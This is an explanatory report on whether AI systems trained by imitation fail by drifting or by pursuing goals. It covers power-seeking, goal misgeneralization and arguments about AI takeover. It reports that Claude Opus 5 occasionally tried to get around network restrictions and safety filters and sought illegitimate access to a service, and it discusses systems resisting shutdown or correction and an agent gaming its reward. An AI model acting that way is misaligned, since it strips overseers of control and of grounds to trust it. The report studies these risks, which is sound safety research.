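# Do AI systems trained by imitation fail by drifting rather than by pursuing goals?

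## Learning by imitation, learning from reward, and the worry about power-seeking

Imitation learning trains an AI system to copy examples of behavior. Reinforcement learning lets the system act for itself and rewards it for good results. Engineers use both methods, often one after the other, to build robots, self-driving cars and the language models behind chatbots. Some AI safety researchers think the two methods also lead to different kinds of failure. A system trained by imitation may drift into errors in situations that nobody demonstrated, while a system trained by reward may keep competently pursuing a result that nobody wanted. Whether this is true, and whether it makes imitation safer, depends on what each kind of training does to a system.

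### One robot, two kinds of training

A small wheeled robot that delivers restaurant meals along city sidewalks has to choose where to roll next many times a minute, based on camera images, its own position and the direction of the customer. The rule it uses to choose is its *policy*. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, written π(u | x), the probability of taking action u when the world is in state x. In a modern robot, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights.

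Suppose the delivery company already employs people to steer its robots remotely. Each recorded drive pairs what the camera showed at each moment with what the human, called the *demonstrator*, did. *Behaviour cloning* trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a real food-delivery robot. Its policy takes in recent camera frames, GPS readings and a point further along the route, and outputs a short path for the robot to follow.

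The training signal is a penalty of −log π(a | o), where o is a recorded observation and a is what the human did next. In a simplified case with three possible moves (left, right and straight on), a policy that gave the human's move a probability of 0.9 would receive a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave it a probability of 0.1 would receive about 2.3. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection of drives. The penalty does not depend on whether the meal arrived. A well-trained clone still heads for the customer, because the destination is one of its inputs and the human drivers headed there.

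Reinforcement learning can do without the recordings. An engineer writes a reward function, for instance 1 point for each delivered meal and 0 for everything else, and the robot (more often a simulated copy of it) tries things out. As Gammelli and colleagues set out the problem, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a delivery 100 steps away is worth 0.37 points now, and a delivery 200 steps away is worth 0.13. The sum therefore favours quick routes, even if no human has ever shown the robot one.

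REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for this, repeats a few steps. The robot completes a whole trip with its current policy, and the algorithm adds up the reward and changes the weights so that actions from high-scoring trips become more probable. A turn into a quiet side street in the first minute can become more probable because the robot made a delivery twenty minutes later, but so can a pointless detour on the same trip. It takes many trips to tell the two apart, a difficulty Gammelli and colleagues call credit assignment. An *outcome reward* is a reward for the result of a whole attempt rather than for matching a demonstrated action.

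People can often show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. According to He and colleagues, reinforcement learning also needs laborious reward design and realistic simulators, and often yields behaviour that does not look human. A formula can also reward the wrong thing. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recalls an artificial agent whose reward depended on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible to it; it learned to put a bucket over its head. A robot that earned points only for deliveries might learn to cut through flower beds. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because no driver in the recordings cuts through flower beds. But the policy's own small errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations that the recordings do not cover, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

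Inverse reinforcement learning is a form of imitation learning in which an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A robot trained by behaviour cloning copies the expert's right turn at a particular junction and may fail at junctions where the expert never drove. Inverse reinforcement learning could instead infer the expert's preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and apply it anywhere. Because such a system learns from a demonstrator but maximises a reward, the claim that imitators fail by drifting rather than by pursuing goals is most plausible for behaviour cloning.

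Engineers also combine cloning with other kinds of feedback. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, an overlapping team, He, Liu and colleagues (2026), trained a policy by imitation on driving data that included 300 hours they collected from people steering 281 sidewalk robots in different cities. That policy completed 42% of its test trips in simulation. The team then tuned it on about 13,000 frames of corrections, some from human operators who took over when the robot was about to do something unsafe or rude, and some from a planning program in a simulator. This tuning made the correction more probable than the move the robot had been about to make. The method differs from plain imitation because the corrections come from situations the policy itself got into, and from training on an outcome reward because no one scored the deliveries.

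### How a language model is trained

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token based on all the text so far.

Training starts with *pretraining*, which is behaviour cloning on an enormous scale. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in a text, where xₜ is the token that really came next. This is the delivery robot's penalty with the sign reversed. The earlier text replaces the camera image, and the next token replaces the steering. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote the text, though few of them intended it as a demonstration. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on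 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical text on the later stages of training, describes as "knowledge without behavior". The model has absorbed a great deal of information but is poor at following instructions.

Next, developers usually train the base model further on chosen examples, typically pairs of an instruction and a good response. This step, called *supervised fine-tuning*, is also imitation. The objective is the same, but the demonstrations are fewer and better suited to the job. They can also come from another model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in explicit steps, whose outputs its developer used to fine-tune smaller models. Such a student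 may never receive a reward itself, even though the teacher it copies may have received many.

Reinforcement learning usually comes last in training, and it takes two main forms. In the first, human judges compare or score answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Often the scores come instead from a separate model trained to predict the judges' verdicts. The second form uses the simplest outcome reward, in which a program checks the answer. In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer to a problem, and in the last stage of training it receives 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if not. This score doesn't depend on any demonstrated solution, so training can reinforce a way of reasoning that no human has written down, provided it leads to the right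 answer.

Published recipes follow this order closely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes finishing two fine-tuned versions of the language model Mellum 2 with separate runs of reinforcement learning, on tasks for which a program could check every answer. The developers preferred such checks to human preferences because errors in a model of human taste could have swamped the training signal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a large model released in July 2026, reports pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material.

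Today's leading models thus combine imitation and reinforcement learning, and the two interact. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", on the grounds that it can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. On that view, imitation supplies the behaviours and reward selects among them. The selection matters a good deal, since Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use. A claim about how imitators fail therefore applies directly to a base model, but extending it to the product that people use requires further argument.

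### Why a system with a goal might seek power

The worry about power-seeking is older than these training methods. Money, computing power, information and influence help with many goals, and a system can achieve almost none of them once it is switched off. A capable system that persistently pursues almost any goal would therefore have a reason to gather resources and keep running, even if its designers never asked for either. It would also have a reason to resist people who tried to correct it or shut it down. If it were capable enough, it might permanently take control from humans.

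Steve Omohundro made an early version of the case in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) stresses that he reasoned from microeconomics rather than from guesses about machine psychology, so his argument doesn't require anyone to program in a wish to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, because different final goals converge on the same useful means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's means as self-preservation, keeping one's present goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A delivery robot and a robot that maps potholes have different jobs, but both do better if they have a charged battery, can get into locked courtyards and are not switched off. This is harmless in a sidewalk robot, but less clearly so in a system that can plan, write software and persuade people.

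Mild forms of this pattern have already appeared in practice. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it caught occasional attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. This is far from a bid for power, but the model did seek access it didn't have because the access would help with the task. Since Opus 5 was trained by both imitation and reward, we can't tell from these cases which part of its training was responsible.

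Philosophers dispute how far the argument goes. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that intelligent agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The catastrophic version also requires that agents pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees at least some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more for agents with a good chance of attaining near-absolute power.

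These objections mostly don't challenge the assumption that the system has goals and acts on them. Thorstad notes briefly that many arguments for the worry rely on this assumption, and that it may not be obvious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes it explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the most detailed statements of the case. He restricts the argument to systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what gaining power over people would bring them. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. Plane crashes and reactor meltdowns can also do terrible harm, but Carlsmith sets these systems apart because they could actively resist efforts to contain the damage.

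The worry about power-seeking is about systems that pursue outcomes. If a delivery robot has learned only to copy drivers and takes a wrong turn into a street none of them ever used, it may no longer be working toward any outcome. If imitators fail by drifting in this way, does the worry still apply to them?

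## What counts as drift and what counts as pursuit

A robot in a street that no driver ever used could be lost or taking a new route to the customer. To tell which, an observer has to see how the robot behaves when something gets in its way, which a single photograph can't show.

### Fixed ends and varying means

The psychologist William James illustrated the difference between drift and pursuit in 1890 with iron filings and Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo also takes the straightest line to Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another way. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not end at the magnet.

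Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow extended this idea to machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock doesn't qualify because, although someone built it for a purpose, its hands are not moving toward any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does, because it uses its remaining error to keep correcting its course. This is called negative feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

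A missed goal is not enough to show that a system has no goal, because a system can use feedback and still fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light, turns too far, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. That machine is still pursuing the light, though badly.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points toward a small set of target configurations, and still does so after a disturbance. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward 1.414. A satellite in orbit doesn't meet the definition, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and it stays there.

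Flint treats this robustness as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom even if someone pushes it partway back up, but a barrier will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and the robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone.

In this report, *pursuit* means behaviour that keeps heading toward an outcome after a disturbance, using new means when the old ones are blocked. *Drift* means failure in which behaviour after a disturbance is not directed at any particular outcome. *Recovery* means returning to the demonstrated path after a disturbance or reaching the outcome another way.

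A policy can drift without behaving erratically. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving policy that start near the edge of a road. The version trained by self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself, slowed down and steered back to its lane. The version cloned from expert recordings steered too little and ran off the road. The recordings rarely contained such corrections, but the self-play version had often needed them in training.

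### Three disturbances for a delivery robot

Suppose human drivers have recorded a delivery robot's usual route many times. On Monday, a pedestrian shoves the robot onto a lawn. On Tuesday, builders have closed the usual sidewalk, but a side street that no driver used is open. On Wednesday, the customer walks to a bench across the park, where no recorded drive ended, and the app sends the robot the new coordinates.

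Three policies might control this robot. A wanderer has no organised response to situations outside the recordings. A path-returner returns to the nearest situation the recordings cover and carries on from there. An outcome-pursuer heads for the customer by whatever route is open.

| Disturbance | Wanderer | Path-returner | Outcome-pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shove onto the lawn | Stops, or rolls on in no useful direction | Returns to the sidewalk and resumes the route | Returns to the sidewalk, or cuts across to the customer |
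| A closed sidewalk | Stalls or strays | Keeps coming back to the barrier | Takes the side street |
| A customer who has moved | Rolls on with no steady relation to either place | Follows the recorded route to the old address | Goes to the bench |

The shove identifies the wanderer, but it may not distinguish the other two robots. The recorded route leads to the customer, so returning to it makes sense whether a robot's goal is only to get back on the route or to reach the customer. The two behave differently when the closure or the move means that the route no longer leads to the customer.

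Some methods for correcting drift are designed to return a robot to its familiar path, which matters when interpreting robot experiments. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) tested a cloned policy on a pick-and-drop task by moving the robot a random distance. This could put it outside the training data, where the clone alone might behave randomly. An added recovery policy brought the robot back to familiar states, and it then continued the task. *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) similarly uses a learned model of how actions change the scene to steer a clone back toward states that experts demonstrated. Both methods help a robot recover from being displaced, but neither recovery shows that the robot would find a new route if the familiar one stopped working, although other experiments, including *Diffusion Policy* (2023) and *ARSTAG* (2026), have moved the object the robot was handling.

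Being on the recorded path is also an outcome, and a robot that returns to the path pursues that outcome in a modest way. Any claim about pursuit therefore has to name the outcome. A robot that goes to a customer's old address after the customer has moved might be copying a path, or it might be pursuing the old address. Closing the usual street would help to tell which, because only a robot pursuing the address would take another route.

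For the test to be fair, the robot must also receive the new information and be able to act on it. A robot that never receives the new coordinates will go to the old address whatever it is pursuing, and one that cannot climb a curb cannot take a detour over one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, not the absence of a goal. One safeguard is to run another policy from the same situation. *RoboRecover* (2026) reports that one policy can recover from robot states that are hard for another. Its training scenarios include cases where one policy recovered less than 40% of the time but an alternative succeeded more than 60% of the time.

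Arghal and colleagues ran something close to the closed-sidewalk test on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which chose one move at a time on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. Rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. The model was clearly pursuing the goal, though it sometimes detoured for the key. The prompt had explained keys and doors, however, so the experiment is weaker evidence about whether the model could have discovered a new means for itself.

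An experimenter could apply the three disturbances to a language model working on a longer task by inserting a mistake into its half-finished work, disabling the tool it has been using, or changing the user's request partway through. A model that repairs the mistake might only be restoring a familiar pattern of text. If it finds another tool or adapts its work to the new request, that would be better evidence that it is pursuing a goal.

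### Within one attempt and across many

Whether behaviour steers toward an outcome within one attempt is a separate question from whether the failure is the same on every attempt, and all four combinations are possible. A repeated failure therefore doesn't by itself show a hidden goal, though people often take it as a sign of one.

| | Same failure each time | Different failure each time |
|---|---|---|
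| Steers toward an outcome within the attempt | A robot takes every meal to the customer's old address, going round any obstacle | A robot picks a different wrong door on each trip and finds a way to it |
| Does not steer toward an outcome | A cloned car always veers right | A robot strays in a different direction after each shove |

A car that always veers right can easily be mistaken for one pursuing the right-hand ditch, because it ends up there every time. If it started on the far side of the ditch, it would still veer right, away from the ditch, whereas a car pursuing the ditch would turn left.

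Real clones fail consistently in similar ways. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in simulated cars. In the training recordings, a car that had stopped, for example at a red light, nearly always stayed stopped at the next moment. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. This misleading correlation in the training data explains their behaviour without any goal of avoiding the journey, though an observer might suspect one.

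A system can behave inconsistently and still have goals. A robot that picks a different wrong door each morning looks erratic in a month of records, but on any single morning it could still be going around barriers and resisting attempts to turn it back. Changing goals would make it harder for the robot to carry out a plan over many trips, but it could still do harm on any one of them.

The distinction affects how to read *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts, and associates consistent error with pursuit of a wrong goal. This measure separates the columns of the table but not the rows. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as extremely coherent. In reply,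 one of the *Hot Mess* researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure.

### Losing competence or keeping it for the wrong goal

A system that pursues a goal can still fail by pursuing one its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways a system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may do nothing sensible, which is a capability failure, or it may keep its skills but use them for the wrong goal, which is *goal misgeneralization*.

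Their best-known demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent generally ignored the coin and skilfully made its way to the right-hand end. When even 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much better at going for the coin.

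"Move right" could describe a habit as easily as a goal. A second experiment is more convincing evidence of pursuit. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Reaching the corner of a maze often requires moving away from it for a while, so a simple habit of moving up and right would often get stuck.

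They also gave a formal test that compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A "device" here is a fixed policy that nobody has optimised for a goal, and η is how plausible each goal or device seemed beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system gets low intended reward but its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the goal-based explanation than under the device-based one.

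For example, suppose the delivery robot makes a detour to the old address. Give the goal "reach the old address" a prior probability of 1 in 100, and suppose a robot with that goal would take this particular detour half the time. That goal alone contributes 0.005 to the first sum. Suppose also that the devices, taken together, spread their choices evenly over three directions at every junction. A detour with five junctions then has a probability of 1/3⁵, or about 0.004, under the second explanation, so the two figures are nearly equal. With ten junctions, the probability under the second explanation falls to about 0.00002, and pursuit becomes the far better explanation. The result depends on the assumed priors, which would be hard to justify for a large neural network. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities for a small grid world.

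Drift is a capability failure, but a system can also fail in capability while pursuing a goal, as the machine that overshoots the light does. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. Those accidents can still be serious, for example if the system is driving a car.

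The two failures can also call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. Better predictions would probably make it more competent in new situations. But if it has learned the wrong goal, they could make matters worse by helping it pursue that goal more effectively.

### Thermostats, loops and rehearsed recoveries

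A thermostat passes part of the test. It pursues a temperature, but it has only one way to reach it. If someone opens a window, it runs the heater for longer, and if someone turns the dial, the room settles at the new temperature. But if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps sending it the same signal and never switches to another way of warming the room, such as closing the window.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An existing thermostat would not adapt to a change in its heater, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. In reinforcement learning, the training process likewise adapts, but the finished policy generally does not, because its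 weights no longer change. This standard helps locate where goal-directedness comes from, but it is too strict for judging what a finished system might do. A language model with fixed weights can read an error message and try a different tool, which is enough to pass the closed-sidewalk test.

Loops are harder to classify. An agent that repeats the same search all afternoon is persistent, and it may even resume the loop after an interruption. Under Flint's definition, the target can be a repeating cycle of states, so a stable loop could count as an optimizing system. But the agent may not be pursuing the result of the search. If it looks for the information elsewhere when the search tool is disabled, it probably is pursuing that result. If it keeps sending the same failed request, the loop isn't evidence of any goal beyond the loop itself.

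In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied language model agents that had to find a set number of distinct, valid items. In such a task, an agent can make plausible individual moves and still repeat work, submit duplicates or declare success too early. In a retrieval task, a controller that tracked progress eliminated duplicates and succeeded 69–78% of the time. In another set of tasks, a controller that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25–50% of the time, while standard controllers completed none. The persistence came partly from software around the model, so the combined system may pursue an outcome that the model alone would lose track of. An experimenter has to decide which of the two to test.

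The most important case for the argument about imitation is a clone whose demonstrations include recoveries. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) warned that, without such examples, a cloned car "will slowly drift off the road". Its training data included images from cameras to the left and right of centre, as if the car had strayed, paired with steering that would bring it back. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) describes disturbing a human driver's steering during the recordings and training the policy on the driver's corrections but not on the disturbances. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as another skill for people to demonstrate to a robot.

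A clone trained this way may handle a shove well and still just be returning to a path it learned. Drivers could also record detours around closed streets and trips on which the customer moved. Success on those same streets would still be weak evidence of pursuit, since the clone could have learned each detour as another path. An experimenter would need to test it with closures and destinations unlike any in the recordings. If the clone still finds its way to the customer, it is pursuing the delivery, even though its training never rewarded it for making one.

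## The argument that drifting systems are less prone to seek power

A delivery robot trained by imitation that gets lost on unfamiliar streets does its job badly, but it is also unlikely to seize power. *2-D Robustness*, a short note from 2019, suggests that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused rather than stay competent at pursuing the wrong objective, because a competent one might hinder attempts to shut it down.

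Applied to imitation, this thought becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Imitators make errors that carry them into *off-distribution states*, meaning situations unlike those in their training data.
2. Nothing in imitation training organises their behaviour in those states around an outcome.
3. Seeking power takes many coordinated steps, kept up against obstacles.
4. So an imitator's failures are less likely to involve power-seeking than the failures of a system trained on reward.

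### Where the argument could fail

Premise 1 is the least controversial. A copying error changes what the system sees next, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. The premise would be false of a system whose training data covered nearly everything it met, or of one that could get help before a mistake mattered. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator of the second kind, which can query the demonstrator as it learns. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit, and that the queries quickly become rarer. For example, if human drivers would almost never roll a delivery robot into a canal, there is a limit on how likely this kind of imitator is to do so, though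 the limit may be higher than the drivers' own rate. Such a robot would be safer because it can get help from a driver, who must be on call, and not because it drifts.

Premise 2 can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that imitation training does not reward outcomes, which is close to true by definition for behaviour cloning. The argument needs the strong reading, that the trained policy does not steer toward an outcome in unfamiliar states. The strong reading could be false even if the weak one is true, because the best way to predict people who plan may be to reproduce some of their planning, as David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposed in 2019.

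Carlsmith, whose 2021 report set out the case for worrying about power-seeking, supports premise 3 in detail in a 2025 essay on what power-seeking requires. According to Carlsmith, a system must be able to plan, and its planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to plan without a plan driving what it writes. The system also needs "adequate execution coherence", so that its later behaviour carries out the plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities. It has to consider an option that involves taking power, and to care about some result in the world over a long enough period for the power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

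A drifting system would most obviously lack execution coherence. Suppose it has a 95% chance of staying on plan at each step and never recovers once it leaves. It would complete a 50-step plan about 8% of the time, but a 5-step plan about 77% of the time. Premise 3 is therefore weakest where gaining power takes few steps. Getting round a network restriction, as Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to do, may take only a few. Carlsmith considers a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily by many different routes, and asks when a takeover would be rational for it. Such easy routes would leave less time for drift to disrupt the plan. People might also give a system power that it never sought.

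Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is about the share of failures that involve power-seeking, not their number. Suppose a cloned system fails 1,000 times a year and one in 1,000 of those failures is an attempt to grab power, while a reward-trained system fails 50 times a year and one in 100 of its failures is such an attempt. The cloned system's failures are a tenth as likely to be power grabs, but it attempts one a year, twice as many as the reward-trained system.

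The argument also leaves out cases where imitation succeeds. A system that perfectly copies a power-seeking demonstrator will seek power without drifting.

### Safety from copying well

A different argument for the safety of imitation addresses those cases. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept its extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. But an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, because it is trained to be indistinguishable from people. Most of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, many of which involve a goal-seeking subroutine that takes over the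 imitator from inside.

The drift argument depends on the imitator making mistakes, whereas Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on it making few, so better imitation strengthens their argument and weakens the drift argument. Both arguments contrast imitation with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter think that reward-trained agents planning over the long term pose a serious risk of extinction, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without imposing the same rules on imitators.

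Their conclusion is narrower than the drift argument's, since a system could seek a lot of power without threatening human survival. For example, a system that schemed its way to the top of a company would be accurately imitating what some humans do.

The argument also doesn't automatically apply to the chatbots people use. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for straying from an imitative base model. They show that this penalty may not reliably control what an advanced agent does.

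### Copies that are neither faithful nor aimless

Copying can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so the two arguments together don't rule out every dangerous case. The worrying case is a system that copies people's competence well but copies their limits, restraint or goals badly. The first argument covers systems that copy people successfully, since they act like humans and no human has taken over the world. The second covers systems that fail to copy people, since they act aimlessly and are therefore in no position to take over.

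Suppose the delivery company's recordings show drivers handling curbs, gates and crowds thousands of times. The drivers also stay out of private courtyards, but few recorded trips pass a courtyard with its gate open, so the recordings rarely show a driver seeing a shortcut and declining to take it. A clone could learn to drive well and head for the customer without learning this restraint. It would then drive smoothly through an open courtyard gate, which is neither drifting nor faithfully copying the drivers. Restraint is harder to demonstrate than skill because it consists largely of things people don't do, and a recording shows it clearly only when someone had the opportunity to do them.

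Human limits may be harder still to copy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation would not keep a system at human level. A language model learns from almost everything people have written, so it can draw on more knowledge than any one person has. It can also use software tools, search through options at great speed and run as millions of copies that exchange information far faster than people can talk. Having only one body, limited working hours and a slow way of communicating has helped stop any one person from controlling everyone else. A system doesn't take on these limits by learning to predict what people write, so ordinary human ambition might be much more dangerous in an AI system than in a person.

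Cohen and Hutter argue that a system smart enough to take over the world should be smart enough to distinguish how humans plan from how an optimal planner would. That seems right when the training data show how humans plan. It is less reassuring for a situation no human has been in, such as being able to act in a million places at once, because the data don't show what a human would do there.

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives another reason to expect partial copies. In any rich domain, most realistic systems can't match human behaviour exactly, so it matters how they approximate it. This weakens the argument that a system which does what it predicts its user would do is safe because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of trials the pile collapses. A robot that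 learns from this person can stack the blocks only by taking ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as a human would. Judged by how often its behaviour matches the person's, the robot does best by knocking the blocks over every time, which matches in 5% of trials. Stacking them slowly would never match, because the person never stacks slowly.

The block-stacking robot is harmless because it retains the failure but not the skill. However, its errors are not random, and what a copy retains depends on its abilities and on how training measures its match to the original. A copy might therefore not always lose competence. The video-game agents that Langosco and colleagues trained kept their skills and lost the intended goal, but they learned from reward, so they don't show that imitation would separate skills from goals.

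### Human habits as the source of safety

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is very pessimistic about future AI but thinks that imitation keeps present language models from being ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that there are only two explanations that work in practice for how an AI achieves impressive things. One is consequentialism, in which a system has goals and searches for actions that achieve them, by any means available. Byrnes expects this to produce ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. The other is imitation. An imitator isn't ruthless by default because the people it copies aren't, though Byrnes doesn't expect this protection to last to superintelligence.

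Byrnes's earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2* describes how pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A person who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but will join it only if they want some or want to fit in. A language model copies what it reads without any such motive, and it picks up human habits and desires along with the words.

Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to pretraining. In a partly invented example, a model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on tasks with checkable answers. Pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in that improvement. Counting this way makes pretraining look overwhelming, although a user would notice the difference between 0.1%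 and 30%. A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also sketches what kinds of behaviour a model has at each stage. After pretraining, much of it is incoherent or grumpy. Most of the nice behaviour would stay nice if circumstances changed, but a smaller part would turn treacherous if the opportunity arose. Training on human preferences then removes most of the incoherent behaviour, but it can't separate the two kinds of niceness because they look the same to a judge. These proportions are not measured, but if they are roughly right, a finished chatbot's safety comes mostly from the human habits it copied and little of it comes from drift, since its developers have trained away much of the incoherence.

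### Whether people would take power if they could

This makes human character more important to the argument than it first appears. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint in 2024, a commenter named Matthew objected that the only reason no one has taken control of humanity is that no one has been able to. There is therefore no historical evidence of what people would do with that ability, and no assurance about what a good imitation of them would do.

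Another participant replied that extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty, so few would take big risks to gain control over everyone. People also tend to gain power gradually, and with many imitators existing at once, it would be hard for any one of them to get far ahead. Matthew answered that gradual gains reflect what people can do rather than what they want, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people took $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance to get away with it. Matthew still thought imitation was probably safe because imitators were unlikely to become powerful enough to be dangerous, but warned against relying on weakness as a long-term safeguard.

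Matthew was also fairly confident that the vast majority of people would not want human extinction. The objection therefore leaves much of Cohen and Hutter's case against extinction intact, but it weakens any inference that an AI system won't seek power because it imitates people well.

Readers of Byrnes's 2026 essay had a similar dispute. One argued that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless when they hold a lot of power and can get away with it. Another replied that if most people are that ruthless, laws and social norms must restrain them remarkably well, and might restrain AI systems too. The first commenter doubted that they would, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them. The dispute depends on whether people stay decent only because others can enforce it, which would be harder to do with a very capable imitator.

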